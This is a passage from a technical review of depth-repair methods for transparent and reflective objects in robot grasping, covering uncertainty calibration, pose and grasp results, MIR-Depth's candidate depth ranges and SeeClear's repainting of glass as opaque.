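Another test comes closer to counting confident errors. The team split the object pixels into a more certain half and a less certain half. On HouseCat6D, a set of household scenes, depth was wrong by more than a factor of 1.05 for 3.5% of the more certain pixels and 23.5% of the less certain ones. On GraspNet-Trans, the shares were 21.7% and 43.3%. For an object 50 cm away, an error of this size is at least about 2.5 cm, enough to spoil the grasp in the bottle example.

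### Calibration across datasets

To turn U into an expected error, the team fitted a single scaling factor on data like the training images. It then used negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, to measure how well the rescaled uncertainties predicted the errors on the eight new datasets. The factor improved the score on seven datasets but worsened it on GraspNet-Trans, from −0.69 to −0.50.

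Calibration also varied with distance. If an interval should contain the true depth 90% of the time but does so only 50% of the time, the coverage gap is 40 percentage points. On HAMMER, the average gap was about 4 points for surfaces 20–40 cm away and 40 points for those 80–100 cm away. A designer who set a threshold using nearby objects could not rely on it across the whole table.

### Poses, grasps and real trials

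The team also tested whether the repaired depth and its uncertainty helped with three practical tasks:

| Measure | Raw camera depth | Repaired depth | Repaired depth with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object poses within 5° and 2 cm | 6.7% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| Object poses within 10° and 5 cm | 25.4% | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Grasp score on GraspNet-Trans | 15.9 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| Ten top-ranked grasps that would collide | – | 56.0% | 53.9% |
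| Successful grasp attempts, real arm | 54.4% | 76.7% | 70.3% |
| Objects cleared, real arm | 88.0% | 99.0% | 93.8% |

In the pose test, a program estimates an object's position and orientation from a sample of its points. The uncertainty version picks each point with a probability of

C = 1 − (U − U_min)/(U_max − U_min),

where U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest uncertainties in the image. The added benefit was small: the 1-point gain on the strictest measure is less than the variation between training runs. Repairing the depth helped much more, but only after the team retrained the pose program on repaired depth. Without retraining, the share of poses within 5° and 2 cm fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

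The weights C cannot serve as a fixed stop threshold, because the program rescales them for every image. A pixel with an uncertainty U of 0.3 gets a weight of 0 if the uncertainties in the image run from 0.1 to 0.3, but 0.82 if they run from 0.1 to 1.2. Even an image with no reliable depth would normally contain some pixels with a weight near 1.

For grasping, the team multiplied each proposed grasp's score by C at the grasp's centre and reranked the grasps. This lowered the share of top grasps that would collide with an object or the table, and slightly raised the grasp score, which also measures whether a grasp would hold. Averaging the uncertainty over the whole region around the gripper lowered the collision share further, to 51.4%.

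When the team instead used C to leave out uncertain points before proposing grasps, collisions rose to 57.4%. Uncertain pixels often lie along edges and thin parts, so removing them makes objects look smaller than they are. A planner that deletes uncertain points can likewise treat occupied space as free, so it is safer to keep them as possible obstacles when checking for collisions.

The real trials used 20 cluttered scenes of five objects each, many of them transparent or reflective. Repairing the depth raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 32. Ranking the grasps by uncertainty then lowered the rate by 6.4 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 15 to a gain of 3, so the loss may be due to chance. Low uncertainty about depth does not guarantee a stable grasp. In one failure, the arm attempted an unstable grasp on an off-centre part of an object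 where the uncertainty was low.

These trials counted successful grasps, not collisions along the path. The network takes about 226 ms per image, which is fast enough for planning before a movement (about 1.3 s on this arm) but too slow for rapid corrections during one.

### What the uncertainty did with false readings

To test whether feeding the predicted uncertainty back into the network helps with false readings, the team also compared the full network with a version that received a constant map instead. The table shows the share of object pixels with a final relative error above 5%. A reading counts as false if its own error exceeds 5%.

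| Camera reading and monocular depth | HAMMER, constant map | HAMMER, uncertainty | GraspNet-Trans, constant map | GraspNet-Trans, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reading, monocular depth wrong, the two disagree | 59.8% | 47.9% | 54.4% | 69.8% |
| False reading, monocular depth wrong, the two agree | 48.9% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 71.6% |
| False reading, monocular depth right | 41.3% | 37.9% | 48.8% | 69.1% |
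| Hole, starting depth wrong | 39.1% | 31.5% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Hole, starting depth right | 14.6% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Accurate reading | 4.9% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The uncertainty helped correct false readings on HAMMER but made them worse on GraspNet-Trans, even where the monocular depth was right and the initial disagreement should have revealed the error. False readings account for 77.5% of the overall increase in error on GraspNet-Trans. The network also preserved accurate readings better, so it may have learned to rely more on the camera's readings, whether or not they were correct.

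The second row corresponds to the bottle for which both sources give the depth of the wall. Its pixels have a starting uncertainty of at most 0.05 and make up 3.5% of object pixels on HAMMER and 3.8% on GraspNet-Trans. The comparison does not include the final uncertainty, so it doesn't show how many of these pixels ended up as confident errors.

The effect of the feedback also depends on the starting depth. In versions of the network without robust rescaling and hole filling, feedback lowered the mean relative error on GraspNet-Trans from 0.077 to 0.065. Stacked transparent objects remain a problem in every version because the network returns only one depth per pixel.

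### Scoring holes and false readings separately

An average over all glass pixels can hide how a method handles false readings. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores false readings separately from holes. Its network receives a colour image, the camera's depth and a mask of the transparent objects. It makes a first estimate, then compares candidate depths in three ranges around or beyond that estimate.

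If the first estimate for the bottle is 60 cm but its true depth is 50 cm, the narrowest range misses the true depth, because it runs only from about 55 to 67 cm, in steps of roughly half a centimetre. The middle range runs from 43 to 100 cm, with steps of about 1.5 cm near the bottle. The widest runs from 10 cm to 2 m, but its steps near the bottle are about 10 cm. The network can make a large correction with a wide range and then refine it with a narrower one. It uses the camera's reading as one input and can move away from it.

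On TransCG, 19% of the pixels on transparent objects were holes. The team counted a hole as repaired if the new depth was within 20 mm of the truth, and did the same for readings that had been wrong by more than 20 mm:

| Method | Holes repaired | False readings repaired | Mean error where the camera gave a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSD | 43.2% | 0.0% | 32.1 mm |
| BP-Net | 48.5% | 0.8% | 32.3 mm |
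| DFNet | 63.3% | 41.5% | 22.5 mm |
| ReMake | 91.3% | 88.5% | 7.1 mm |
| MIR-Depth | 92.3% | 89.7% | 5.6 mm |

PSD and BP-Net fill nearly half of the holes but leave almost every false reading in place. Both were trained on ordinary scenes, where a camera's readings are usually right. The other three were trained on TransCG, and ReMake and MIR-Depth were also given the masks, so the gap doesn't come from network design alone.

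The repairs are less reliable on other datasets. Without further training, MIR-Depth had a mean error of 33 mm on the glassware images that Xu and colleagues collected and 122 mm on ClearPose, another transparent-object dataset. An arm could not grasp a bottle if the depth estimate were off by 12 cm, so it would need a warning that the estimate was unreliable.

The network calculates how sharply its scores favour one candidate depth. This could serve as an uncertainty estimate, but the network uses it only to combine the ranges. Fu and colleagues show repaired depth maps and proposed grasps from a real arm but do not count successes or collisions. They note that a transparent object against a plain background may have almost no visible edges, and they plan to add views captured as the arm moves.

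### Painting the glass opaque

*SeeClear* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) changes the colour image instead of the depth map. It marks the transparent objects, and an image-generating network repaints them as if they were opaque, with realistic shading. An ordinary monocular network then estimates the depth from the repainted image. To train the repainting network, the team rendered 66,000 pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the object is transparent or opaque.

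Repainting the transparent objects in ClearGrasp's real photographs reduced Depth Anything 3's root-mean-square error on those objects from 24.0 to 21.5 mm and MoGe-2's from 56.8 to 26.6 mm. Shading mattered, since filling the objects with flat colours instead raised Depth Anything 3's error to 33.1 mm. This supports Costanzino and colleagues' earlier advice against painting over glass with plain colours at test time.

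The remaining errors are large for a robot arm. With repainting, Depth Anything 3 put only 51.3% of the pixels on transparent objects within a factor of 1.025 of the true depth, which is an error of about 1.3 cm at a distance of 50 cm. The team also aligned the depth maps with the true depth before scoring them. The main tests include no robot trials and no uncertainty estimate.

Repainting could also make errors harder to detect. If the generating network gives the bottle the wrong shape, the depth network receives a clear picture of an opaque object with that shape. Its uncertainty would then reflect how hard the painted object is to measure, not how likely the painting is to be wrong. Generating several painted versions and comparing their depths might expose some of these errors.
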